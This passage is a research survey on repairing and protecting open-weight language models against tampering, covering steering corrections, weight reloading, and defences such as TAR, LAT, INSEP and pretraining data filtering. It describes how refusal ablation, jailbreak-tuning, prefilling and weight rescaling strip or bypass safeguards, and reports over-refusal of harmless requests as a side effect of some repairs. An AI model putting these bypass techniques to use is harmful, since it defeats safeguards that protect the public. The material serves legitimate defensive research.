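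This is strong evidence that careless edits remove answers more easily than they install them, though it comes from one small model and one kind of question. It's weaker evidence about attackers and defenders. An attacker who wants a shopping assistant to name a particular brand also has to install a chosen answer, which is as difficult as making a repair. Repairs may also be easier than the targeted edits suggest, because those edits forced an answer that didn't fit the prompt, while a repair would restore one that does. But the search for the best setting relied on knowing which answer to look for, and a defender who needs the model won't know the right answer to every question.

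### Leaving a mistake without correcting it

Simple counting explains part of the difference. Suppose a question has N possible answers, only one of them right, and an edit moves the model to a different answer at random. A right answer always becomes wrong, while a wrong answer has a 1/(N − 1) chance of becoming right. With 50 state capitals as the possible answers, that chance is about 2 percent. With two possible answers it is 100 percent, so any edit that reliably changes the answer to a yes-or-no question corrects every wrong answer it is applied to.

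Decisions about using tools lie between these extremes. An AI agent with access to a tool can call it, answer directly, ask for more information or decline. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, tried to correct mistakes in these decisions by steering. A small classifier reads the model's activations and flags requests where the model seems to be making a known type of mistake, such as calling a tool when it should decline. The software then runs the flagged request again with a steering vector meant to correct that mistake.

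On Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, the classifier flagged 200 wrong decisions and 93 right ones. Steering corrected 107 of the wrong decisions, turned 46 into different mistakes and left 47 unchanged. It also broke 52 of the 93 right decisions, for a net gain of 55 correct decisions. Raising the classifier's threshold didn't help much, because its confidence didn't predict which right decisions steering would break.

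Still, 107 of the 153 wrong decisions that changed became right, or 70 percent, compared with the one third expected from counting alone. Random vectors of the same length gave a net gain of only 14 decisions, so the direction of the push clearly mattered on this model. On Mistral-7B, however, the calculated vector gained 12 decisions, while random ones gained 29 on average. A random push can fix more decisions than it breaks when a classifier applies it mostly to mistakes, so the rule that random changes break things applies to models that are mostly right to begin with.

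Li and Li then fixed every setting in advance for three more models and tested each once on new data. None of the 59 random vectors they tried on each model matched the calculated one. But they had set a stricter standard for calling the result a repair. Among other conditions, more than half of the mistakes that changed had to become correct, by a margin chance couldn't explain.

Only Qwen3-8B met the standard, with steering succeeding on 38 of 52 changed mistakes. The results for Qwen3-4B (37 of 64) and Gemma-2-9B (17 of 27) were too close to half to meet it with samples of that size. The test would have needed about 245 changed mistakes to detect a true rate of 58 percent. The Qwen3-8B result is also weak evidence about side effects. Steering broke none of the model's 211 right decisions, but it affected only six of them, which is consistent with a breakage rate as high as 39 percent among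 affected decisions.

### Pushes beyond the normal range

Large edits can also do damage because the later layers of a model learned to work with the activations that training produced. Xu and colleagues studied this with pairs of opposite answers to the same prompt, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. If P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities that the model gives the two answers, they define

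preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log(S / (1 − S)), where S = P₊ + P₋

Suppose both answers start with a probability of 0.2, and a strong push changes them to 0.09 and 0.01. The model now favours the first answer nine to one, but S has fallen from 0.4 to 0.1, because most of the lost probability has gone to other text. (Real probabilities for whole answers are far smaller.)

In a Gemma and a Qwen model, utility was highest with almost no edit and fell as the edit grew in either direction. Preference first changed in proportion to the edit's strength and then levelled off. Steering vectors, LoRA adapters and ordinary weight edits all followed this pattern. Xu and colleagues suggest that natural activations lie in or near a thin region of activation space, and that later layers handle activations less reliably the further they are from it. Curves based on this idea fit the data well, but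 that fit doesn't show that the region exists. The utility measure is also strict, since it falls whenever the model comes to prefer a third answer, even a sensible one.

If the explanation is right, a defender who steers against an attack can add to the damage. Say an intruder adds a vector a of length L at some layer, and the defender adds another vector b of length L at the same place to cancel it. If c is the cosine similarity between b and −a, the leftover displacement has length

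L√(2(1 − c))

If b matches the intruder's vector exactly (c = 1), nothing is left over. At c = 0.9 the leftover is 0.45L, and at c = 0.5 it is L, so the activation is as far from its natural position as it was before the defender acted. Choosing a better length for b helps only a little, reducing the leftover at c = 0.5 to 0.87L. A defender who has recovered the intruder's exact vector avoids this problem, but one who only sees that answers have gone wrong has to estimate the direction.

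Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found that some behaviours get worse whichever way a model is steered. The study steered four open models toward and away from each behaviour and had a language model rate their free-text answers from 0 to 4. Steering toward hallucination and steering away from it both raised the hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08. Steering away from refusal lowered the refusal score from 2.62 to 2.25, but steering toward it also lowered the score slightly, to 2.51. Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Each score rests on 24 prompts per model, and nobody checked the judge against human ratings, so the small drop in refusal when steering toward it may be noise. Even so, the results give no sign that reversing a vector that weakens refusals will strengthen them.

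### Sparing what still works

A change that restores one behaviour is a poor repair if it damages others. Raj also measured how strongly a model can be steered before that happens, using 56 cases that covered four models, seven behaviours and two directions. In each case, he looked for the strongest useful steering that kept losses on three general tests within a fixed limit, then checked the same steering on new questions.

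When he limited the loss of general ability to one percentage point, he found a usable push in only 24 cases, and 9 of those (37.5 percent) both changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on the new questions. With a three-point limit, 40 of 55 did both (72.7 percent), and with a five-point limit, 43 of 56 did (76.8 percent). Most pushes that failed at the one-point limit failed on general ability, since 23 of the 24 still changed the intended behaviour. Some may have failed because there was too little data, since a push passed only if the data could rule out a loss above the limit.

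The limits also protected only the abilities the three tests covered. Under the three-point limit, scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10 points on average. With only 64 questions, however, the drop was clear in just 14 of the 56 cases.

*PatchBench* looks for damage closer to the behaviour under repair. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, collected 400 harmful requests that particular open models had really answered. For each request they generated 19 harmful variants, which a repaired model should also refuse, and 10 harmless neighbours, which it should still answer. Half of the neighbours share the original's structure and half reuse its alarming words. They then tested four ways of steering models back toward refusal. These results show how much the side effects vary:

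| Method and model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless neighbours answered | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional steering, Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2% → 81.5% | 97.1% → 70.8% | −0.1 points |
| AlphaSteer, Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1% → 92.5% | 98.6% → 94.2% | −4.9 points |
| AdaSteer, Mistral-7B | 32.2% → 77.2% | 99.2% → 96.0% | −11.9 points |
| Constant refusal vector, Gemma-3-4B | 18.2% → 87.1% | 98.8% → 28.4% | −17.2 points |

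Conditional steering applies the refusal vector only when the activations match a pattern typical of harmful requests. It did not lower Llama's MMLU score, but the model stopped answering about a quarter of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. AlphaSteer and AdaSteer, which adjust the steering to each request, kept the model answering far more of these harmless requests in the cases shown, but they reduced its general ability more. Applying a constant vector to every request did badly on both measures.

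Removing refusals is easier than restoring them. Refusal ablation only slightly reduces a model's general ability, and the attacker wants the model to comply with everything. A defender wants the model to refuse some requests and not others, so the repair has to tell them apart. This difference seems to be the best reason to expect attackers to have an advantage, rather than any general rule that damage is permanent. However, Canesse and colleagues repaired weaknesses that the models had from the start, whereas a model that has been tampered with may still contain most of what it needs to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

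### Where steering has worked

The best evidence that steering can restore behaviour concerns honesty. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) tested steering on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they know. It reports that steering raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 53.6 to 81.2 percent.

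They had the model answer 50 questions about its own failures twice, under instructions to be truthful and under instructions to deflect, and trained a classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The classifier supplies a direction v of length 1 and a boundary m. For each token, the software computes the dot product ρ = h·v. If ρ is below m, it moves the activation to a target value s inside the honest range:

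h′ = h + (s − ρ)v

Other tokens stay as they are. For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then ρ is 2. With m = 3 and s = 5, h becomes (3.8, 3.4), whose dot product with v is 5. Unlike a fixed steering vector, this method adjusts the size of the change for each token, so the defender doesn't need to know how far an attack has moved that token's activation.

The same direction also worked on a Llama-3.3-70B model damaged by fine-tuning on risky financial advice. The fine-tuning had lowered the model's MASK score from 56.3 to 46.2 percent, and steering raised it to 79.4 percent. The direction came from the model before this fine-tuning and still worked after the weights changed. In the game Among Us, where some players must lie to win, steering those players toward honesty raised their opponents' win rate from 49 to 95 percent.

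These effects are large, but the damaged model didn't return to its original behaviour. It ended up considerably more honest than before the damage, while other problems remained. Fine-tuning had raised its share of misaligned answers from 0 to 41 percent, and steering reduced that only to 24 percent.

The steering that produced the strongest results on MASK also made the model's answers to everyday requests worse. On Llama, many ordinary tokens fall below the honesty boundary, so the software moves them too. A judge preferred the steered model's answers to everyday requests over the unsteered model's only about 9 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no loss. A gentler version, which pushes each token in proportion to how far it falls below the boundary, reached 75.5 percent on MASK and won about 42 percent of those comparisons. Steering can therefore move a model back toward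 a known trait, but preserving the rest of its behaviour requires a somewhat weaker correction.

### Running a bias attack in reverse

*Noise Out, Bias In* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, October 2026) uses one mechanism both to attack and to defend diffusion language models. These models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, predicting each blank repeatedly before choosing its token. An intruder inside the serving software can therefore track how likely a target answer is and adjust a steering vector before the tokens are final.

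A test of the attack on LLaDA-8B-Instruct used 400 questions about people of different races, each in three answer orders. The questions give too little information for an answer, so the right response is to say so. The unmodified model picked the attacker's target group 1.8 percentage points more often than the alternative. The attack widened this gap to 16.7 points, and 7.8 percent of outputs became invalid. The gap depended largely on answer order. It was 39.5 points when the target was option A and averaged 5.3 when it was B or C.

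For the defence, Hashmi and colleagues reversed the sign, so that the software pushed the probability of the target answer toward zero. This held the gap at 0.2 points, with 1.8 percent invalid outputs. The defence started from the unmodified model's gap of 1.8 points, not from the 16.7 that the attack had produced, so the experiment shows that the reversed mechanism is stable but not whether it could undo a large bias. The defender would also have to know which answer to suppress.

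The attack also needed careful tuning. When Hashmi and colleagues replaced the adjustable push with a constant one of the same average strength, the gap reached only 3.5 points and 20.8 percent of outputs were invalid. The constant push was too weak for some questions and too strong for others. An attacker who wants a particular answer therefore faces the same problems with strength and side effects as a defender, and feedback from the model helps both.

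### Fine-tuning around the damage

Behaviour can also return without anyone identifying the edit. Glass and colleagues applied refusal ablation to five open models with 3 to 14 billion weights, then trained them on ordinary data. On average, the models refused 90 percent of harmful requests before the edit and 6 percent after it. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on sample answers, they refused 61 percent, even though only about 0.1 percent of the samples were refusals.

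The edit itself stayed in place. Let E be the change that ablation made to the weights, and U the change that fine-tuning made afterwards. The fraction of the edit that training reversed is

−⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

where ⟨U, E⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and ‖E‖² is ⟨E, E⟩. The fraction is 1 if training exactly undoes the edit and 0 if the two changes are perpendicular. Its highest value in any run was 0.0079, or 0.79 percent. The models must have learned to refuse by some other route, which Glass and colleagues did not trace.

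This weakens the argument from lost information. Ablation deletes part of the edited matrices, but a model can rebuild the behaviour from what remains. The recovery here was almost accidental, and a defender who deliberately trained for refusals would probably recover more. It is less certain whether the recovered models refused only harmful requests, because the evaluation did not count refusals of harmless ones.

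Recovery also depended on the type of training. The refusal rate was still only 7 percent after reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model scores answers that the model writes itself. This may be because a model that almost never refuses rarely writes a refusal that could be rewarded. Glass and colleagues caution that the two kinds of training used different data and settings, so the results don't fairly compare the methods.

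### Replacing the model instead of repairing it

An operator with a clean copy of the model can reload it instead of repairing the altered one. Reloading restores every behaviour at once, and the operator doesn't need to know what the intruder changed, which direction to correct it in, or which behaviours to leave untouched. It's also quick. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 gigabytes, which a server can typically load in seconds or minutes.

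Reloading the weights isn't enough to stop an attack that runs as added code, like the bias attack on diffusion models. The operator must also close the route the intruder used, or the intruder can make the same change again. The reloaded copy also has to predate the tampering, which is hard to establish if nobody knows when the tampering began.

Reloading does not undo harm that has already happened. Users may have acted on false answers, and an agent may have sent messages or changed files. Suppose a service gives a million answers a day and an intruder alters one in a thousand. If the operator notices after 90 days, users will have received about 90,000 altered answers. Cutting the reload time from an hour to five minutes would prevent only about 40 altered answers. Noticing the intrusion sooner can therefore prevent far more harm than reloading faster. The inference providers in the Dragos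 experiment had failed to notice data theft for months.

A clean copy is less useful to a company that has fine-tuned a tampered model, because going back to it means repeating the fine-tuning. Keeping the fine-tuned model is also risky. The results of Glass and colleagues suggest that ordinary training can leave an edit almost untouched in the weights, and that its effect on behaviour sometimes survives too. Steering may be worth its side effects here, at least for a while. It is otherwise an awkward repair, because Herbster and colleagues took their honesty vector from the undamaged model, and an operator who still has that model could run it instead.

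If an open-weight model's refusals have been removed, anyone who has the altered copy can usually restore them by downloading the original. But the person who removed the refusals doesn't want them back, and the developer can't replace other people's copies, so the developer has to rely on safeguards built in before release.

### Which versions of the claim hold up

The claim that behaviour is harder to restore than to break is well supported for undirected changes to a model that mostly works. Random edits easily remove correct answers but seldom produce a particular new one, and this imbalance grows with the number of possible answers. This favours an intruder who only wants to make a service worse.

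The claim that behaviour is harder to restore than to break is much less convincing when applied to attackers in general. An attacker who wants the model to give particular false answers, in good prose and without obvious side effects, needs the same knowledge and control as someone repairing it. Making an open model comply with every request is easier than either task, because the model no longer has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Restoring selective refusals through activations is probably harder than removing them, but none of these studies attacked a model and then compared the effort of the attack with that of a full repair.

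Broken behaviour can be restored. Steering and fine-tuning have both brought back much of what earlier changes removed, and reloading the original weights brings back everything. In a hosted service, the intruder's lasting advantage is the time before anyone notices. With open weights, the attacker's advantage is that the developer doesn't control the copies, so the developer couldn't apply even a perfect repair to them.

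## Can a model be trained to resist tampering?

A developer who publishes a model's weights can protect the model only before release. Most safeguards hide a capability without removing it. Refusal training, for example, teaches a model to decline a dangerous biology question but leaves it able to answer. Unlearning trains a finished model to do badly on a chosen subject. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), it also tends to obscure hazardous knowledge rather than remove it, and researchers have broken leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

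The main alternative is to filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the model the missing capability instead of just unlocking a hidden one, which takes suitable data as well as computing power.

### Training against a simulated attacker

The best-known attempt to stop attackers from recovering a hidden capability is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. They then repeatedly simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model, measure how well the safeguard survived, and adjust the original weights so that it survives better next time.

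The objective therefore has two levels. Let θ stand for all the model's weights. On the inner level, the simulated attacker takes several steps of fine-tuning and gets new weights:

θ′ = attack(θ)

On the outer level, the developer looks for the θ that minimizes

λ₁ × (average of L_resist(θ′) over the simulated attacks) + λ₂ × L_keep(θ)

L_resist is small if the safeguard still works after the attack. L_keep is small if the unattacked model still predicts ordinary text well and its residual stream stays close to what it was before this training. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each goal counts.

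An exact gradient of L_resist would have to account for how a change in θ alters every step of the attack, which takes a lot of computation. Tamirisa and colleagues instead treat the attack as a fixed shift, so they compute the gradient at θ′ and apply it to θ. Suppose θ is a single number, 2, and the attack moves it to 5. If the gradient at 5 is 1.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, the developer changes θ from 2 to 1.85.

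The choice of L_resist mattered a lot. Models trained to make the attacker's training loss as high as possible resisted only the first few steps of an attack. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues instead reward high entropy, meaning that the attacked model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Training with this objective eventually held back the simulated attacker for the whole run. For refusals, they reward the attacked model for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

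In tests reported in 2024, with as many as 28 attack set-ups, TAR resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning while preserving the model's general abilities. Ordinary unlearning did much worse in the same tests. One unlearning method cut the model's score on biosecurity questions from 70.5 to 33.2 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent, but the attacks brought it back to 60.1 percent on average.

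### Disturbing activations during training

Latent adversarial training, or LAT, simulates an attacker who changes activations rather than weights. An inner search finds a disturbance δ, within a size limit, that makes the model misbehave when added to its activations h. An outer step then changes the weights so that the model behaves well despite the disturbance:

minimize over θ: the maximum over allowed δ of L_safe(θ, h + δ)

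Representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its own activations when they start to represent harmful material. An attacker who gets past a refusal may then still receive no usable answer. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) note in *Deep Ignorance* that combining rerouting with LAT works much like TAR, except that the simulated attacker changes the model in a different way.

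### How the claims held up

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes a retest of TAR by Qi and colleagues. They overturned TAR's original conclusions by varying details such as the random seed, the learning-rate schedule and the fine-tuning data, all of which an attacker can change.

TAR also damages the model it protects. In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) fine-tuned models for 500 steps to recover biosecurity knowledge. Every 100 steps, they multiplied each model's error rate on biosecurity questions by its accuracy on general tests. A model's score is the area under the resulting curve, so it is high only if the model keeps getting biosecurity questions wrong and stays accurate on the general tests.

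Llama 3 8B scored 0.321 with LAT, 0.297 with rerouting and 0.145 with TAR (the paper's text gives 0.161). The undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316, so LAT made almost no difference and the other two did worse than no defence. Each test had only 100 questions, and the undefended model is a slightly newer version, so small gaps mean little. TAR's gap is larger. Its average error on biosecurity questions was about 92 percent, while random guessing among four options would give 75 percent, so the model probably often failed to give a valid answer. Its general accuracy was only about 14 percent.

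*TamperBench* tested 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights against nine kinds of tampering. For each model and attack, a search tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10 percent. Harmfulness was scored from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. Every model, including those with TAR, LAT and rerouting, reached at least 0.74 under some attack. The most harmful attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful examples that also contain a jailbreak prompt.

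TAR lowered the worst result by 0.12 compared with the undefended model. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored about 45 percent. Most of the loss came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. Larger size didn't protect models either. After a harmful LoRA fine-tune, Llama-3-70B scored 0.93 on harmfulness, higher than the 8B version's 0.83.

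Some defences help against weak attacks. In one *TamperBench* experiment, the attacker could take only 64 training steps, and only 2 percent of the data was harmful. A defence called Booster, which simulates one harmful training step and penalizes the attacker's progress, reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B after tuning of its settings. Against full-strength fine-tuning, however, harmfulness stayed at 0.82 or above with both defences in this experiment, even after tuning. Such training may protect a company that fine-tunes a model carelessly better than it stops someone who is trying to remove the safeguards.

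Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences against attackers who train for longer. They applied each defence to four models, then fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps, at each of three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the defended model ended up more harmful than it was at the start. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 for harmfulness, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

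One defence, VAA, did resist attack on one model, Zephyr, where harmfulness never exceeded 0.069. But the defended model had lost much of its ability before the attack, scoring 0.425 on general tests compared with 0.664 for the undefended version. Other defences are designed so that harmful fine-tuning destroys the model's usefulness. With one of them, CTRAP, the attack on Zephyr cut general ability from 0.574 to 0.501 but raised harmfulness from 0.028 to 0.521, a trade-off most attackers would probably accept.

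Zloczower and colleagues argue that these defences all fail because they protect the weights only within a limited region or against a short simulated attack, and nothing enforces the protection once training leaves that region. Developers can simulate stronger attacks, as in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). Its method, PATCHER, continued to outperform other defences as the number of attack steps grew. But the attacker still decides how much to train after seeing the weights.

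### Attacks that skip training

An attacker may not need to fine-tune a model to unlock a hidden capability. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried refusal ablation and prefilling, neither of which needs gradients. In prefilling, the attacker writes a compliant opening for the answer and lets the model continue. They tested both methods on models defended with TAR and with SEAM, which trains a model so that learning harmful answers makes it worse at harmless ones.

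Across models and benchmarks, they sum up the result as a rise in attack success from below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent. These are the success rates on Llama-3.1-8B before and after refusal ablation:

| Benchmark | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

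A request counts as a success if any of 96 combinations of layer and strength worked on it, which makes the attack look more effective than it is. But with only ten combinations, chosen on separate prompts, ablation still succeeded against SEAM on 70 to 96 percent of requests. Prefilling alone had little effect on this model, although it worked better on smaller ones.

TAR looks much stronger than SEAM here, but its figures vary within the paper. For ablation against TAR on HarmBench, the paper elsewhere reports 77 percent rather than 33, under what it describes as the same search. In a later experiment on BeaverTails, the figure is 83 percent rather than 26. TAR also started at 29 percent on HarmBench, so "below 10 percent" doesn't describe every case. The TAR model scored only 47 percent on MMLU, compared with 68 for the original, so part of its apparent safety may come from being less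 capable.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports a similar weakness in three other models. It tested two attacks, one that combined prefilling with malicious system prompts and another that ablated refusals. Harmful responses rose substantially, even in a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard and in SafeLM, whose developers had built safety into pretraining.

### Why resistance doesn't carry over

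Fine-tuning makes a model harmful through many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the attacker's loss fastest. A defence can slow this down by making the loss gradient small or misleading near the released weights. Ablation doesn't use the gradient, because it rewrites the weight matrices in a single step.

In a simplified example, a model's loss on harmful tasks depends on a single weight w, and is almost flat between w = 0 and w = 10 before falling steeply. Fine-tuning from w = 0 with a slope of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.1 moves w by only 0.0001 per step, so it would need about 100,000 steps to cross the flat region. An attacker who edits the weight directly can set it to 10 in one step. Real models have billions of weights, and nobody has shown that every fine-tuning defence works by creating a flat region, but the example shows why a defence can work well against fine-tuning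 and fail against direct edits.

TAR's objective has the same gap. It averages over a training set made up entirely of fine-tuning attacks, so it doesn't reward the model for resisting other kinds of edits. As long as the model still contains the knowledge needed to answer, an attacker needs only one kind of edit that it doesn't resist. Casper and colleagues suggest training against a more varied set of attacks, since existing methods each cover a narrow class.

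Kuo and colleagues tried adding abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). At each training step, they compute a refusal direction for every layer and ablate the one whose removal makes harmful answers most likely. They then change the original weights to make those answers less likely after the ablation, and train the model without the ablation to keep refusing.

On Llama-3.1-8B, ART cut the success rate of ablation from 99 to 65 percent but left that of fine-tuning at about 77 percent. TAR cut fine-tuning to 50 percent but ablation only to 83 percent. With both defences, fine-tuning succeeded 43 percent of the time and ablation 67 percent. The combination therefore protects better than either defence alone against an attacker who can choose the method, but that attacker still succeeds on about two requests in three. On a small Gemma model, ART also raised refusals of harmless requests from 0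 to 11 percent.

### Hiding the refusal direction

Several defences from the second half of 2026 are designed to stop the attacker from finding a useful refusal direction. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, replaces the activations that trigger refusal with random substitutes and adjusts the matrices that read them so that the model behaves as before. Refusal after ablation rose by only 2.16 points on Llama-3-8B and by 14.7 points on Gemma-2-9B, which lost more general ability.

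*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) plants a decoy signal in the weights so that the attacker removes it and leaves the real refusal mechanism in place. Young (2026) reports in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that this cut one ablation tool's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 88.7 to 18 percent.

The method with the best results so far makes harmful and harmless prompts harder to tell apart along the refusal direction. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, measure each prompt's activation along that direction and define separability as

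d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

where m₁ and v₁ are the mean and variance for harmful prompts, and m₂ and v₂ those for harmless ones. If the means are 4 and 0 and both variances are 1, d is 8. Bringing the means to 0.5 and 0 cuts it to 0.125. At that point, the difference between the averages carries little information about refusal, and removing it should do little damage.

A model could lower d by no longer distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. To prevent this, the training also rewards the model for reproducing its original refusals and helpful answers. Its refusals therefore have to depend on something other than the direction that ablation removes.

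Brugere and colleagues compared their method with six others on eight models with 1 to 14 billion weights. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B. Heretic is a public tool that automatically searches for the most effective ablation. ReFAT is an older method that trains models to keep refusing after ablation. A classifier scores harm from 0 to 1.

| Defence | Harm after standard ablation | Harm after Heretic | Responses that address the question | MMLU |
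|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 98.7% | 78.2% |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 99.5% | 78.3% |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.60 | 96.6% | 77.7% |
| LAT | 0.61 | 0.86 | 83.3% | 77.5% |
| Representation rerouting | 0.80 | 0.91 | 98.7% | 78.5% |
| Refusal aliases | 0.04 | 0.05 | 52.7% | 66.3% |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.85 | 98.8% | 78.2% |

Refusal aliases had the lowest harm scores, but only because the model often stopped making sense, so a test of resistance also needs to measure usefulness. ReFAT's result is surprising because Young cites an earlier test in which ReFAT cut attack success on Llama-3-8B from 53 to 10 percent. The two tests used different models, judges and attacks. Brugere and colleagues also retrained every defence themselves with its published settings, which may not suit every model.

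INSEP's results are strong evidence that it resists today's ablation tools, but they don't show whether it would resist a determined attacker. Brugere and colleagues did not test it against fine-tuning or against an attacker who searches for a new refusal direction on the defended model. Most of the attacker's prompts also came from sources that overlap with those used in training.

Attackers are also moving away from methods that target a single direction. Young tested Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, now Heretic's default, which adjusts each matrix so that its outputs for harmful prompts resemble those for harmless ones. It never computes a refusal direction, so a decoy may not affect it. Newer models are not reliably harder to unlock this way. When Young compared older and newer releases in five pairs of ordinary open models, the newer one kept anywhere from 26 percentage points less refusal to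 34 points more after the attack.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues instead removed text about dangerous biology before training began. Their filter first finds documents that contain at least two terms from a technical word list. The stronger version removes all of these, about 8 to 9 percent of the documents. The weaker version runs a small classifier on some of them and restores those it labels harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

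O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is close to weapons work but not itself hazardous. The models trained on filtered data scored near chance when they had to complete an answer without seeing the options, and the researchers found no loss of general ability.

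The researchers then fine-tuned the models on biology papers from the filtered subject area. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid representation rerouting, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject.

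Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that an outsider could easily answer by reading the abstract of a scientific paper. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts. Adding representation rerouting prevented this, but fine-tuning a model and also giving it the abstracts defeated every defence they tried. A model that can search the web could find such documents itself.

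Data filtering also suits some harms better than others. O'Brien and colleagues found that another project's models, trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out, did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in relatively few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. A model can write a scam email using skills it learned from ordinary emails, so there is no small set of documents to remove.

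### How fast can a model learn what it never saw?

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) argues that a model's lack of knowledge doesn't guarantee that it will learn slowly. The paper's simplest example is a model that outputs ax for an input x of −1 or 1, where the right answer is x. With a = 0, the output is always 0 and contains no information about the answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², whose gradient at a = 0 is −1, so one training step with a learning rate of 1 gives a = 1 and makes every output correct. The input already contained the answer, and training only had to connect it to the output.

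They also showed that an attacker can rescale a model's weights so that it trains faster, without changing its outputs. Attention compares tokens using the product of two sets of weights, called queries and keys. Multiplying one set by α and dividing the other by α leaves their product the same but changes how gradient descent updates the weights.

If a model depends only on the product ab, one small gradient descent step changes that product by about −ηg(a² + b²), where η is the learning rate and g is the slope of the loss with respect to the product. When a = b = 1, a² + b² is 2. When a = 8 and b = 1/8, it is about 64, so the product changes about 32 times as fast, even though both versions start with ab = 1 and therefore behave identically.

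Rosati and colleagues applied this to the models from *Deep Ignorance*. They fine-tuned them on WMDP-Bio for 293 steps, and got these accuracies:

| Model | Training questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled with α = 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling in the other direction made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. The researchers conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance after accounting for this effect.

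That goes further than the experiment supports. On held-out questions, the rescaled filtered model remained 6 points behind the unfiltered one, though the gap is uncertain with only three runs per model. The comparison also sped up only the filtered model, whereas a fairer test would use the fastest version of each, in line with the paper's own theory. Results from 293 steps of plain gradient descent also can't show what happens over 10,000 steps of training on scientific papers. The experiment does show that the number of steps an attack takes depends partly on an arbitrary feature of the weights that an attacker can change in a single pass.

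Results from other subjects are mixed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but not other proteins, and the effect tended to be greater in larger models. That is encouraging, because one might expect larger models to make up for the missing proteins by using related data.

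*DETER* (2026) is less encouraging. It used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in, in models with up to about 1 billion weights. At the largest size, a filtered model needed training on only 100,000 tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. Training against medical text during pretraining raised this to about 2.1 million tokens, which is still only 0.01 percent of the tokens used in pretraining. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because predicting medical text is a different test from answering expert questions, but they suggest that filtering's durability depends heavily on the subject and on how researchers measure recovery.

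### How much should an attack have to cost?

Researchers usually count fine-tuning steps, but an attacker can run many steps for little money. Training a 6.9-billion-weight model takes about 6 × 6.9 billion operations per token, so training it on 305 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. One modern data-centre processor running at 400 trillion operations per second could do this in about nine hours, and renting it for that long would cost perhaps a few tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run a few thousand more.

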